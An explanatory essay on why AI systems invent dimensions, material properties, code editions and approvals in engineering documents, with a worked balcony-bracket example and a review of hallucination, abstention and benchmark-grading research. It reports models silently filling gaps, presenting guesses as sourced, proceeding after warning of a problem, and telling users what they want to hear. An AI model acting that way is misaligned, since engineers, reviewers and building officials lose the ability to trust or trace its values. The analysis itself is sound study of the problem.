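# Preventing AI systems from inventing dimensions, material properties, code requirements and approvals

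## Where engineering data gets its authority, and how a model produces a value

AI systems that help engineers with design work sometimes supply a dimension, material property, code requirement or approval that no document or authority gave them. This is usually called fabrication, which means stating a value as if a source supported it when none does. A fabricated value may be right, but readers cannot tell whether it is.

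Engineers already use AI for tasks that involve such values. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists finding design codes and standards, designing structural elements and writing reports among the current uses. It suggests review by a senior engineer as the safeguard against an AI design error. Review works well when a number looks wrong, but less well when a number looks plausible and has no source, because the reviewer then has to ask where each value came from, including the ones that raise no suspicion.

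An authoritative source is the document, database or body that determines a value for a given project. A gap is a value that the task requires but that no authoritative source available to the system provides. Which source is authoritative depends on the kind of data.

### What settles a value

A dimension gets its authority from the issued drawing, meaning the version that the responsible designer has released for use. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), an international standard for reading such documents, extends the word "drawing" to "the total package of documentation specifying the workpiece", and some manufacturers now keep the governing dimensions in a 3D model. Designers also revise drawings after release, so a dimension taken from a genuine but superseded print can be wrong for the job.

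The conventions strictly limit what a reader may do when a dimension is missing. CATIA Help's *Principles and Fundamental Rules*, part of the documentation for a widely used design program, restates the rule from the 1994 edition of ASME Y14.5, the American standard on dimensioning. Dimensions must be complete, and the reader may neither measure a feature off the drawing nor assume a size. The only exceptions are templates, printed wiring and similar undimensioned layouts on stable material, and even those need control dimensions. *Fundamental Dimensioning Rules*, a paraphrase of the 2018 edition, has the same prohibition. The rule against inventing dimensions is therefore decades old and was written for human readers.

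Construction contracts add a procedure for handling discrepancies. Under the standard US federal clause, *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (1997), a contractor who finds a discrepancy in the figures must promptly submit it to the Contracting Officer, who acts for the government on the contract and must answer in writing. A contractor who makes an adjustment without that answer does so at its own risk and expense. The Department of Veterans Affairs supplements the clause with *Specifications and Drawings for Construction* (2019), which ranks written figures above scaled measurements and requires the contractor to verify the figures before laying out the work. The supplement also makes the contractor responsible for details that the drawings omit if the design clearly needs them. If a drawing omits the diameter of a necessary hole, the contractor must still drill the hole, which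 makes it convenient to guess the size.

Material properties usually involve a specification, which sets out what the material has to be, and a test certificate, which records what the supplier or a laboratory measured on the batch that arrived. NASA's *KSC-GP-435, Volume I*, the drawing manual of the Kennedy Space Center, requires a drawing to identify the material completely or refer to a document that does, including any applicable "type, grade, class or conditions". Condition matters a good deal for aluminium. An alloy number such as 6061 denotes a chemical composition, while the temper, a suffix such as T6, denotes the heat treatment or working that the metal has had. Soft, annealed 6061 has only a fraction of the strength of 6061-T6, so an alloy number without a temper is not enough to determine the strength.

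Code requirements get their force from law, which varies by jurisdiction. A model code is a text that a private organisation writes for governments to adopt. The International Code Council, which publishes the model codes that most US states draw on, updates them every three years. A jurisdiction adopts a model code by enacting a law that cites its title and edition. The law contains the full text of the jurisdiction's changes but not the model code itself, so a reader needs both to know the requirement in force. Oklahoma's *Adopted Building Codes* page, for example, carries only the state's amendments, and a reader has to find the base codes elsewhere.

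Editions differ from place to place. In April 2026, the Council's *Master I-Code Adoption Chart* (2026) showed the International Building Code in its 2012 edition in Texas, its 2021 edition in Massachusetts and its 2024 edition in New York. Alabama had the 2021 building code but the 2015 edition of the International Residential Code, which covers houses, so identifying the right edition there requires the type of building as well as the state and year. Illinois had no statewide edition of either code, only local adoptions.

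The chart also went out of date quickly. It listed the 2021 building code for Utah, but ICC NTA's *Utah Adopts New I-Codes* (2026) reports that by 1 July the state had moved to the 2024 edition while keeping the residential code at 2021. It listed the 2012 residential code for Texas, but in August the International Code Council's *Texas Strengthens Building Safety and Resilience by Adopting 2024 International Codes* (2026) announced the 2024 edition. The Council warns on the chart that not every jurisdiction reports its adoptions, and it refers readers to the jurisdiction for amendments, so even the publisher's own table is only a starting point.

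A competent engineer without the original document can still reach a defensible number by calculating a suitable hole diameter or testing a piece of metal. Nobody can derive an approval this way, because it is a decision that only a person or body entitled to make it can make. Until they do, the product is not approved, however safe it is. The evidence for an approval is the authority's own record.

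People can also easily mistake one body's statement for another's decision. ICC-ES's *What is an evaluation report* explains that the Council's evaluation service publishes findings on whether a building product, component, method or material complies with code requirements. These reports are only advisory, though builders and designers often treat them as permission. ICC-ES's *General Questions* states that the authority having jurisdiction, typically the local building department, makes the final decision on acceptance. The service keeps all current and valid reports on its website, so a search that finds nothing may mean that no current report exists.

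Contracts can narrow the meaning of "approved" further. In the federal *Specifications and Drawings for Construction*, it means approved by the Contracting Officer unless the text expressly provides otherwise. Contractors submit shop drawings, which show in detail how they will make and fit the parts. Any work they do before the officer approves these drawings is at their own risk, and approval does not relieve them of responsibility for errors in the drawings. An assistant that writes "approved" in a specification under this clause is therefore making a claim about an act of the Contracting Officer, whether or not anyone intended it.

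### How a language model produces a number

A large language model is a program that, in the definition of Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs4All*, has learned from massive amounts of text to estimate the conditional distribution of the next token given the prior context. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or one or more digits. In symbols, the model estimates

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

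The software around the model picks one token from that distribution, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection of text (pretraining) and then on narrower examples of the work they want it to do (fine-tuning). Both stages change the probabilities but not the process of generating one token at a time.

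Suppose the text so far ends with "bolt-hole diameter:". The model assigns probabilities to "11", "12", "14" and other continuations, based on patterns it learned from similar specifications. If the prompt also contains a drawing note that gives 14 mm, the probability of "14" rises steeply, and the model in effect copies the note. Without such a note, the probabilities are spread more evenly, and the model still produces one of the candidates. "Not given" is also a possible continuation, and its probability depends largely on training. The model uses the same basic process to copy a value as to invent one, and that process does not include looking anything up.

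Design models often generate shapes this way too, by writing a computer-aided design (CAD) program, a script whose commands build a part through steps such as drawing a rectangle, extending it to a thickness and cutting a hole of a certain diameter. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, note that researchers increasingly use CadQuery, a scripting language built on Python, mostly because current models are particularly good at Python. A sample command in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) rounds the edges of every circular hole on a surface, with the setting "radius=0.25". A person sketching by hand can leave that radius blank for the time being, but a script that needs a radius generally won't run without one, so it has to contain some number. Yuan and colleagues observe that users' descriptions often omit critical dimensions,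 such as the radius of an inner circle, and that existing fine-tuned models then make them up.

Developers commonly add three things to the basic model, and all three will come up repeatedly.

In retrieval, a program searches a document collection, such as a firm's drawings or a state's building code, and pastes the best-matching passages into the prompt before the model answers. The model can copy from these passages but doesn't have to, and it still generates a response when the search returns the wrong edition or nothing useful.

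A tool is a separate program that the model can call, such as a calculator, a product register or a CAD engine. The model generates a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. In *TOOLCAD*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to build shapes by calling a CAD engine step by step. A lookup in a register can return a value with a known origin. A CAD engine, however, will cut a hole of whatever diameter the model passes to it, so its precise, well-formed output is no evidence that the diameter is correct.

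Structured output makes the model fill in a schema, a fixed list of fields and permitted values. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) presents and tests LLMForge, a system that turns a plain-English request into a completed schema and then turns that into a solid shape. Each hole has numeric fields for its position and diameter. The validation step checks that the required fields are present, that the part type is one of the four allowed and that the parameters are numeric, but the schema has no field for where a number came from.

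The diameter field does not record where its value came from. If a user asks for M5 holes, meaning holes for a bolt with a 5 mm thread, the model enters 5.5 because LLMForge's instructions include a table that converts M5 to a clearance hole of 5.5 mm. The field would also contain 5.5 if the user had written 5.5 mm directly, and it could contain 5.5 if there were no table or stated size and the model simply generated a common value. A later instruction tells the model to add a rounded edge if the form has none, with a radius of 5 to 10 per cent of the part's shorter principal dimension. For a dimension of 80 mm, that is a radius of 4 to 8 mm. The user never mentioned this radius, but the geometry engine receives it in the same form as every other number.

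Checking the form therefore gives limited assurance that the values are right. de Curtò and colleagues ran seven models on 97 design problems and scored the results from 0 to 1. In the stricter of their two set-ups, the best four models scored above 0.97 both for filling in the form correctly and for producing a usable shape. The same four scored between 0.876 and 0.888 on whether the hole count, main dimensions and edge treatments matched the reference record for the problem. Newer models will do better on all of these measures, but only the comparison with the reference record bears on whether a number is right, and none of them measures whether the number had a source.

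That last piece of information is provenance, a record of the value's source document, the edition, the place in the document and any conversion applied. The digits don't include this record, so someone has to store it separately when the value enters the system, or it will be lost.

### A bracket with four gaps

One example covers all four kinds of data. A designer is working on a balcony. Its guard, the barrier that keeps people from falling off the edge, has upright posts. An aluminium bracket holds each post, and an anchor fastens the bracket to the concrete slab. The designer asks an AI assistant to complete the partly finished specification for the bracket.

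| Item | What the request leaves out | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt hole in the bracket | The diameter | The issued drawing |
| Aluminium alloy 6061 | The temper | The material specification, with a test certificate for the metal supplied |
| Code requirements for the guard | The jurisdiction and the code edition | The edition that the jurisdiction has adopted, with its amendments |
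| Anchor into the slab | An evaluation report | The evaluation service's own register for the report, and the building department for acceptance |

An assistant could easily return a specification such as "6061-T6 aluminium, 14 mm bolt holes, guard designed to the 2024 International Building Code, anchor approved for use in concrete." It reads like competent work, and an experienced designer might well have picked the same temper. The designer's request supplied the guard, the bolt holes, the anchor, the concrete and the words "6061 aluminium", and the model added the T6 temper, the hole diameter, the code edition and the approval.

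## What counts as fabrication, and what is an estimate, an assumption or a default

Whether the assistant's four additions to the bracket specification are fabrications depends on what information it had and how it worded them. If it had written "temper not given, T6 assumed, please confirm", few engineers would object.

A value is a fabrication when three conditions hold together:

1. The output asserts the value.
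2. No source available to the system supports it.
3. The output presents the value as if a source did.

Truth is not among the conditions.

Under the second condition, a model's memory does not count as a source, because nobody can open it to check the edition or the page. A model has probably seen many standards and data sheets in training, and it often reproduces their figures correctly. A remembered figure is therefore a useful starting point for a lookup, and an assistant can honestly offer it if it says the figure is from memory.

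The third condition depends partly on the kind of document. "14 mm per drawing A-102" clearly meets it if A-102 shows no hole. But readers of an issued specification treat every value in it as settled, so they will assume that even a bare "14 mm" has a source. They would assume much less about the same figure in a brainstorming note. Silent completion, which means filling a gap without telling the user, is therefore fabrication in a specification or certificate, but may only be careless in a rough sketch.

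Researchers usually call this behaviour "hallucination", a term now too broad to be much use here. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, whether or not it was true. They called misrepresentations of the document intrinsic hallucinations and additions to it extrinsic ones, but did not count anything a reader could infer from the document. Other work uses the word for false statements. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates text that conflicts with world knowledge from text unfaithful to the prompt, and lists a kind of "fabrication" under each. The programmer Simon Willison, in *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, quotes Mike Caulfield's complaint that people now call any error a hallucination, "rendering the term worthless".

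Research ethics offers a closer parallel. The US Office of Research Integrity applies a federal misconduct rule to publicly funded health research that defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (ORI, 2025). A scientist who invents a measurement has fabricated it even if a later experiment gives the same number. A finding of misconduct also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the rule excludes honest error. The definition used here leaves out state of mind because it describes an output and doesn't assign blame.

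### Errors and legitimate values that resemble fabrication

A fabricated value differs from a misread one because it has no source to check it against. If the drawing gives 14 mm and the model writes 41 mm, the model has misread a real source, and anyone who reopens the drawing will catch the mistake.

A system can also report a bad source faithfully. Willison describes a Google search summary that announced a sequel to the film *Encanto*, with a release date, based on a fan-fiction wiki. Some readers objected to the word "hallucination" because the model had summarised what it received. Willison accepted the point but still faulted the overall system. An engineering equivalent is a yield strength taken from a web forum. Presenting that figure as the specified strength is fabrication, but reporting it with the forum named as its source is not. Even then, the project still needs a value from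 a source that has authority over it.

Engineers also supply values legitimately without reading them off an authoritative document. The table shows how honest entries for the bracket might read.

| Kind of value | What supports it | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | A calculation, a test or experience, with stated uncertainty | "Mass about 0.4 kg, give or take 20%, from the outline dimensions" |
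| Declared assumption | A stated reason, but no authoritative source | "Temper assumed T6 as a common choice; the strength check depends on it" |
| Default | A named standard's rule for cases the designer leaves unstated | "Tolerance from the general-tolerance standard cited on the drawing" |
| Derived value | Supplied values and a valid rule | "Hole spacing 50 mm: length 80 mm less 15 mm at each end" |
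| Imputed value | Patterns in the other entries of a dataset | "Strength filled in statistically, not measured" |

A value is a default only if a document that applies to the project says to use it when nothing else is specified. "Most people use T6" is a reason to assume T6, but it doesn't make T6 a default. LLMForge rounds edges because its developers instructed it to, which is a software default, and a user who never adopted it needs to be told about it.

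For derived values there is an exact test. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, treat a task as a set of variables, a set of constraints on them, and some values already given. Let Ω be the set of all complete assignments that fit both the constraints and the given values. The target Y is known when

Y(ω₁) = Y(ω₂) for every ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω.

A value is determined when it is the same in every case that is still possible. With the plate length and both edge distances fixed, the hole spacing can only be 50 mm. The hole diameter could still be 12, 13 or 14 mm, so it is a gap, no matter how likely one of those sizes is.

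*Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the conditions a problem needs into explicitly provided, inferable and genuinely missing. If John gave away 3 apples and has 5 left, we can infer that he started with 8. If we don't know how many he has left, no reasoning can recover the answer. Models find it harder to tell inferable from missing information than this example suggests. On a set of harder mathematics problems, GPT-5 without special prompting correctly identified 94% of the complete problems but only 62% of the incomplete ones.

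### Imputation, where guessing is the job

Statisticians routinely fill blanks in datasets. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) defines imputation as replacing missing entries with estimated values according to a predefined strategy. An analyst who imputes a column has asked for estimates and can record which cells contain them, so the third condition is not met and the estimates are not fabrications.

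Their study is also the best evidence here on how good a language model's guesses can be. They took 20 public datasets and 9 synthetic ones, deleted 5, 10 or 20% of the entries, and asked five language models and six conventional methods to restore them. The deletions followed three patterns. Some were purely random, some depended on other columns, and some depended on the hidden value itself, as when a supplier leaves out its worst test results. The score was the normalised root mean square error:

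NRMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²] / (y_max − y_min)

Here ŷᵢ is the restored value, yᵢ is the true value and N is the number of observations. For a strength column ranging from 100 to 500 megapascals, an error of 0.17 would mean that restored values are typically off by 68 megapascals.

The table gives the errors for purely random deletions. MICE cycles repeatedly through the incomplete columns, predicting each from the other columns, and missForest does much the same with decision trees.

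| Method | Public data, 10% missing | Synthetic data, all rates averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.172 | 0.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| MICE | 0.212 | 0.169 |
| missForest | 0.218 | 0.188 |

The ranking reverses on data that the models cannot have seen. Mangussi and colleagues chose the public datasets by asking Gemini for suggestions, because a model would probably know the ones it named. The good scores on those datasets may therefore come partly from recalling the actual tables and partly from general knowledge of typical blood pressures or wine acidities. The researchers also warn about private data, although they tested none. A firm's own materials records fall between the two kinds of data tested, because their column names are meaningful but their numbers are unpublished, and neither half of the experiment shows how a model would perform on them.

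The set-up left the models no way to decline. The prompt forbade "NaN", the usual computer notation for a missing number, and "?". If a model returned an invalid batch, the software retried up to three times and then inserted the column average. GPT-4.1 Nano needed this fallback in 14.94% of cases on the synthetic data, while Gemini and Claude never did. The researchers took this to mean that those two showed no evidence of hallucination, but that inference is weak because the fallback catches malformed output and would accept an invented number in the correct format.

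### Kinds of gap

HL7, a standards body for health data, publishes *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a list of codes for recording why an entry is blank. The codes match four of the six kinds of gap that matter in engineering.

| Gap | Example from the balcony bracket | Nearest HL7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | The designer knows the bolt size but left it out | Not asked |
| Not found in the documents searched | The search returns no sheet for the bracket | Unknown |
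| Nonexistent | Nobody has evaluated this anchor | Not performed |
| Not applicable | The form asks for the temper of the concrete slab | Not applicable |
| Contradictory | The plan shows 14 mm and the detail shows 16 mm | None |
| Superseded | The system has revision B of the drawing, and revision C is in force | None |

HL7 also has codes for information withheld for confidentiality and for values that the workflow should produce later. Both would suit engineering, where suppliers keep some data private and test results arrive late.

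The most harmful mistake is probably treating "not found" as "nonexistent". An empty search result supports the conclusion that something doesn't exist only when the collection searched is complete. A search of the ICC Evaluation Service's website can support the conclusion that a product has no current report from the service, because the site has all of them, but a search of one firm's project folder can't.

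A model may supply a value even when none exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for code that relied on things that were impossible, or plausible but nonexistent, and found that confident fabrication was every model's most common behaviour. In some answers, the model warned that something was wrong and then went ahead, which the study calls hedged compliance. The two oldest models hedged in 4% of their hallucinations, and the three models that hallucinated least did so in 29% of theirs.

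Contradictions are easier to detect than omissions. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), a study of the documents that govern how communicating devices handle messages, distinguishes clauses that conflict from cases that the text permits but never addresses. A checker can find a conflict by comparing passages. With an omission, every sentence may be correct, and the gap appears only when someone asks what a particular message would require. Similarly, two conflicting hole sizes are both visible on a drawing, but a missing size shows up only when someone tries to drill the hole.

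### Missing input, missing knowledge and ambiguity

Some values are public facts that a model may not have learned, such as the clearance hole size a published table gives for a certain bolt. More training or a lookup can supply them. But the hole diameter a designer chose for a particular bracket is not in any training set, so a more knowledgeable model can only make a better guess.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) separates failures of knowledge from failures to follow the input, and puts inventing details that the input omits in the second group. In its example, the input gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. That correction would be welcome in an encyclopaedia, but a drawing is the authoritative source for the dimensions it specifies, so a model should query an unusual diameter rather than replace it with the customary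 one.

*QuestBench* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where the wording of a request allows several readings, from underspecification, where the reading is fixed but a value needed for the answer is missing. "Make an M12 hole" is ambiguous because it could mean a threaded hole or a clearance hole for an M12 bolt. "6061 aluminium" is underspecified because it gives no temper. *LHAW* (2026) makes the same distinction, but *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats ambiguity as one type of underspecification.

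The distinction matters in practice because a missing requirement can leave a system's progress unaffected. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) on instructions with constraints made ambiguous or removed. The agents' completion rate was 5.2 percentage points higher with constraints removed than with ambiguous constraints, and slightly higher than with full instructions. However, all the runs completed with constraints removed failed the checks on those constraints.

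Agents seldom flag such omissions unprompted. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined research agents that search the web and write up answers, and sorted their responses to incomplete questions into Unaware, Assume and Ask. Unaware, meaning silent completion, was the most frequent response for every agent. When agents did notice a problem, they usually stated their assumptions and answered instead of asking. A stated assumption is not a fabrication, even where asking would have been wiser.

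### Hard cases

Under this definition, a guess can be a fabrication even if it turns out to be right. Huang and colleagues gave a model only the opening information from medical cases and made it choose an answer from a list. It chose correctly in 58 to 69% of cases across three question sets, against 86 to 91% with full information. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a correct guess from an answer the information supports, so their own benchmark separately records "final sufficiency", whether the information gathered determines the answer. The medical guesses were not fabrications, because the prompt required a choice and banned explanations, but entering the same guess in a patient's notes as a diagnosis would be fabrication.

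An AI system can legitimately take a clearance hole size from a standard table if the request names the bolt and the output names the table. Such tables often list several fits for one bolt, from close to loose. If the designer specified no fit and the system chooses the normal one, the size still comes from the table, but the fit is an assumption that the output must declare. The system can't use the table for the balcony bracket yet, because the request doesn't name a bolt.

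A dimension scaled off a drawing marked "not to scale" is a fabrication if it is entered as a drawing dimension, even though it was measured from the drawing. The note means the drawing cannot be relied on for measurements, and drafting standards forbid measuring off the sheet in nearly all cases anyway. If the figure is labelled "scaled from the print, rough", it is an estimate that might be good enough for ordering packaging but should not reach the machinist.

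Interpolation depends on a rule that the table may not contain. Suppose a table gives an anchor capacity of 10 kN at a spacing of 100 mm and 14 kN at 200 mm, and the design has 150 mm. A straight line gives 12 kN. By the test for known values, the two rows alone do not determine that number, because the actual capacity at 150 mm could be lower. If the governing document permits linear interpolation, the rule and the rows together determine 12 kN, so it is a derived value. Otherwise it is an estimate and needs to be labeled as one.

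Imputed strength values in a materials dataset are legitimate estimates, and they cause no trouble while the analyst knows how they were produced. But someone may copy one into a specification without the flag that marks it as imputed. Readers will then take it for a measured property, and often for a guaranteed minimum when it was at best a typical value, even if no one meant to deceive them.

### Why a correct value without a source is still a defect

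The argument runs as follows:

1. The recipient of an engineering value relies on its source as well as on the number.
2. If supported and unsupported values look the same, the recipient cannot tell a lucky guess from a supported value.
3. Sources change, and the recipient can update a value only if they know which source it came from.
4. An unsourced value presented as sourced therefore deprives the recipient of something they need, even when the number is right.

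Readers rely on the source most clearly for approvals, where all they want to know is what the authority decided. They also rely on it heavily for code requirements, since a building official will ask which edition applies. Hardly anyone cares about the source for the mass of a bracket in a first sketch.

Reviewers can catch more errors when they know which values are guesses. Suppose a specification has 100 values. Eighty come from sources and are right 99% of the time, and twenty are guesses that are right 60% of the time, near the low end of the accuracy range for Huang and colleagues' model. On average, the specification has 8.8 errors, 8 of them among the guesses. A reviewer who knows which values are guesses can check those twenty and catch about nine in ten of the errors. If the guesses aren't marked, a reviewer who checks twenty values at random catches fewer than two errors on average.

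Values need updating when the documents they come from change. When Utah changed building code editions in 2026, an engineer who had recorded the edition behind each value could list the ones affected. A guess that happened to match the 2021 text would have no edition recorded, so it would be missing from that list and stay in the file after the requirement changed.

The strongest objection is that engineers often make useful guesses, and that what matters is whether the part fits and the balcony holds. Some research supports this. Maynez and colleagues argued that unsupported content is acceptable in a summary if it is factual and improves the summary. In their sample, 77% of the summaries written by BBC journalists contained something the article did not support, mostly background the journalists knew. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also notes that such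 additions can be helpful, but says most researchers treat them with caution because readers cannot verify them from the source. The imputation results also show that a model's guesses can be more accurate than those of established statistical methods, at least on familiar data.

Engineers also guess, but they label their guesses. A calculation sheet has a list of assumptions, and a preliminary drawing is marked preliminary. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post, passes on the writer Scott Alexander's description of AI errors as "shameless guesses", and what he calls shameless is roughly the lack of a label. An engineer who wrote an assumed temper into a final specification as though the mill had certified it would be in trouble even if the metal turned out to be T6. The missing label is a better objection to models' guesses than their inaccuracy. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of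 the extrinsic additions by their systems were wrong, but those systems date from 2020, and inaccuracy becomes a weaker objection as models improve.

The objection is partly right where labels are more trouble than they are worth. If a drawing flags forty trivial values, readers learn to ignore flags, and nobody needs a note on the edge radius of a throwaway mock-up. Better accuracy would also reduce the reviewer's problem, perhaps to very little. But it would not let anyone trace a value after a revision, and the building department would still have to accept an anchor that the AI predicted it would accept.

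## Why models fill gaps with plausible values

A model completing the bracket specification could write "temper not given" as easily as "T6", but training and testing both push it towards "T6". Pretraining teaches it to produce plausible text even about facts it had no chance to learn. Most tests give no credit for admitting a gap, and later training often favours answers that look complete.

### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

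In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares generating a statement with judging whether a statement is valid, which it calls the Is-It-Valid problem. Generating is in a sense the harder task. A model that generates only valid statements must give invalid ones almost no probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to sort valid from invalid. If valid and invalid statements about a certain kind of fact are hard to tell apart, the model will also make errors when it generates statements of that kind, even if its training text contained no errors.

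To put this exactly, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. A judge built from the model faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are wrong ones picked at random from E. The judge labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong statements. Let err_iiv be the share of test statements that the judge mislabels, and err the share of the model's own output that is wrong. Then

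err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution assigns to them.

Suppose the bolt hole in the bracket has ten plausible diameters, only one of which is right, and nothing in the training text indicates which. The model gives each diameter a probability of 0.1. The threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11, so the judge labels all ten wrong, including the right one. It mislabels the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. Under the bound, err is at least 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The actual error rate is 0.9, because the model picks the right diameter one time in ten.

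The bound permits a low error rate if δ is large, but pretraining tends to make δ small. The training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to text that occurs. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by some factor would improve the model's score on this objective, training has not finished, and more training should remove the discrepancy that δ measures. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text very poorly.

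Kalai and colleagues then apply the bound to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, so that nobody could infer one from the others. For these, the error rate after pretraining depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. With a billion training examples, the third term is also about 0.005. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) will therefore get at least about 19% of birthday questions wrong.

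The link between facts seen only once and errors comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, the chance that the next observation will be of something new is also about a fifth. The model's unavoidable errors fall on the questions it has never seen answered. For example, it has learned what a birthday looks like but may have no information about a particular person's birthday.

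Many engineering identifiers are like this. A part number often has a prefix for the product family, followed by digits the manufacturer assigned in sequence. A model can learn the prefix from hundreds of examples but can only memorise the digits, so an invented part number tends to look convincing. Clause numbers depend on how a committee ordered a chapter and can change between editions, which leaves conflicting numbers in the training text. A project-specific dimension, such as the bracket's hole diameter, is an even clearer case because the training data doesn't contain it.

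Models rarely make errors on facts that people repeat very often. For example, a great many published tables give the same diameter for a standard M5 clearance hole.

The analogy with birthdays weakens where a value has few plausible alternatives. With ten possible diameters, the second term in the bound is 2/9, or 0.22, which cancels a singleton rate of 20%. Designers also prefer some sizes to others, so a model's guess will often be right. But err counts only false statements, so a model that guessed common hole sizes well could have a low error rate while constantly fabricating values.

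The theorem also allows for training text that includes "I don't know". A base model produces such statements about as often as they appear in its training text, and they seldom appear in finished specifications, because someone fills in the blanks before issuing the document. In most of the specifications used for training, a number follows the words "bolt-hole diameter".

Models can also learn errors from their training text. The three different birthdays showed that the model was guessing, but when many web pages repeat a wrong value, a model may give that same value every time. This is a particular problem with material properties.

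### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train some of this habit out after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage it. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so even a wild guess is a better strategy than "not given".

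A survey of ten popular benchmarks found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale that can give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but under its guidelines that answer may still score lower than a fair one that contains hallucinations.

The alternative is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

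p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. The same model should answer when the threshold is low:

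| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. It also proposes changing mainstream tests this way, including SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. A separate hallucination test would have little effect while nearly every other score still rewarded guessing.

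For engineering data this solves only part of the problem, because the threshold applies only to the chance that a value is right, not to its source. If a model assigns a 95% probability to the bracket's aluminium being T6, stating T6 earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average even at t = 0.9. The scoring still rewards the model for asserting a temper that nobody specified. To discourage fabrication, a grader would also have to check where the value came from.

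At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It asks difficult factual questions and gives a net score from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

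Models have improved a great deal since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct, which means a net score of at least 58. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a low figure means that the model usually declines when it doesn't know. However, these questions have answers, and a better-informed model can give more of them. They don't test how a model responds to a request with a missing hole diameter.

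### Later training and missing inputs

After pretraining, developers typically train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to give answers that people prefer, and then reward it for answers that pass a program's checks. Any of these stages can encourage gap filling.

People's preference for agreement is a problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in all five deployed assistants it examined. That evidence concerns opinions and corrections more than missing data, but someone who asks for a finished specification will probably prefer one without blanks, at least until they discover that a value is wrong.

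The best evidence from 2025 on missing inputs is the benchmark *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, alongside answerable ones. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, unknown answers or answers that have changed since training. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

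The study tested 20 models and measured recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions that called for it. Asking for clarification or pointing out the missing information counted as abstaining. A smaller language model marked the answers and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

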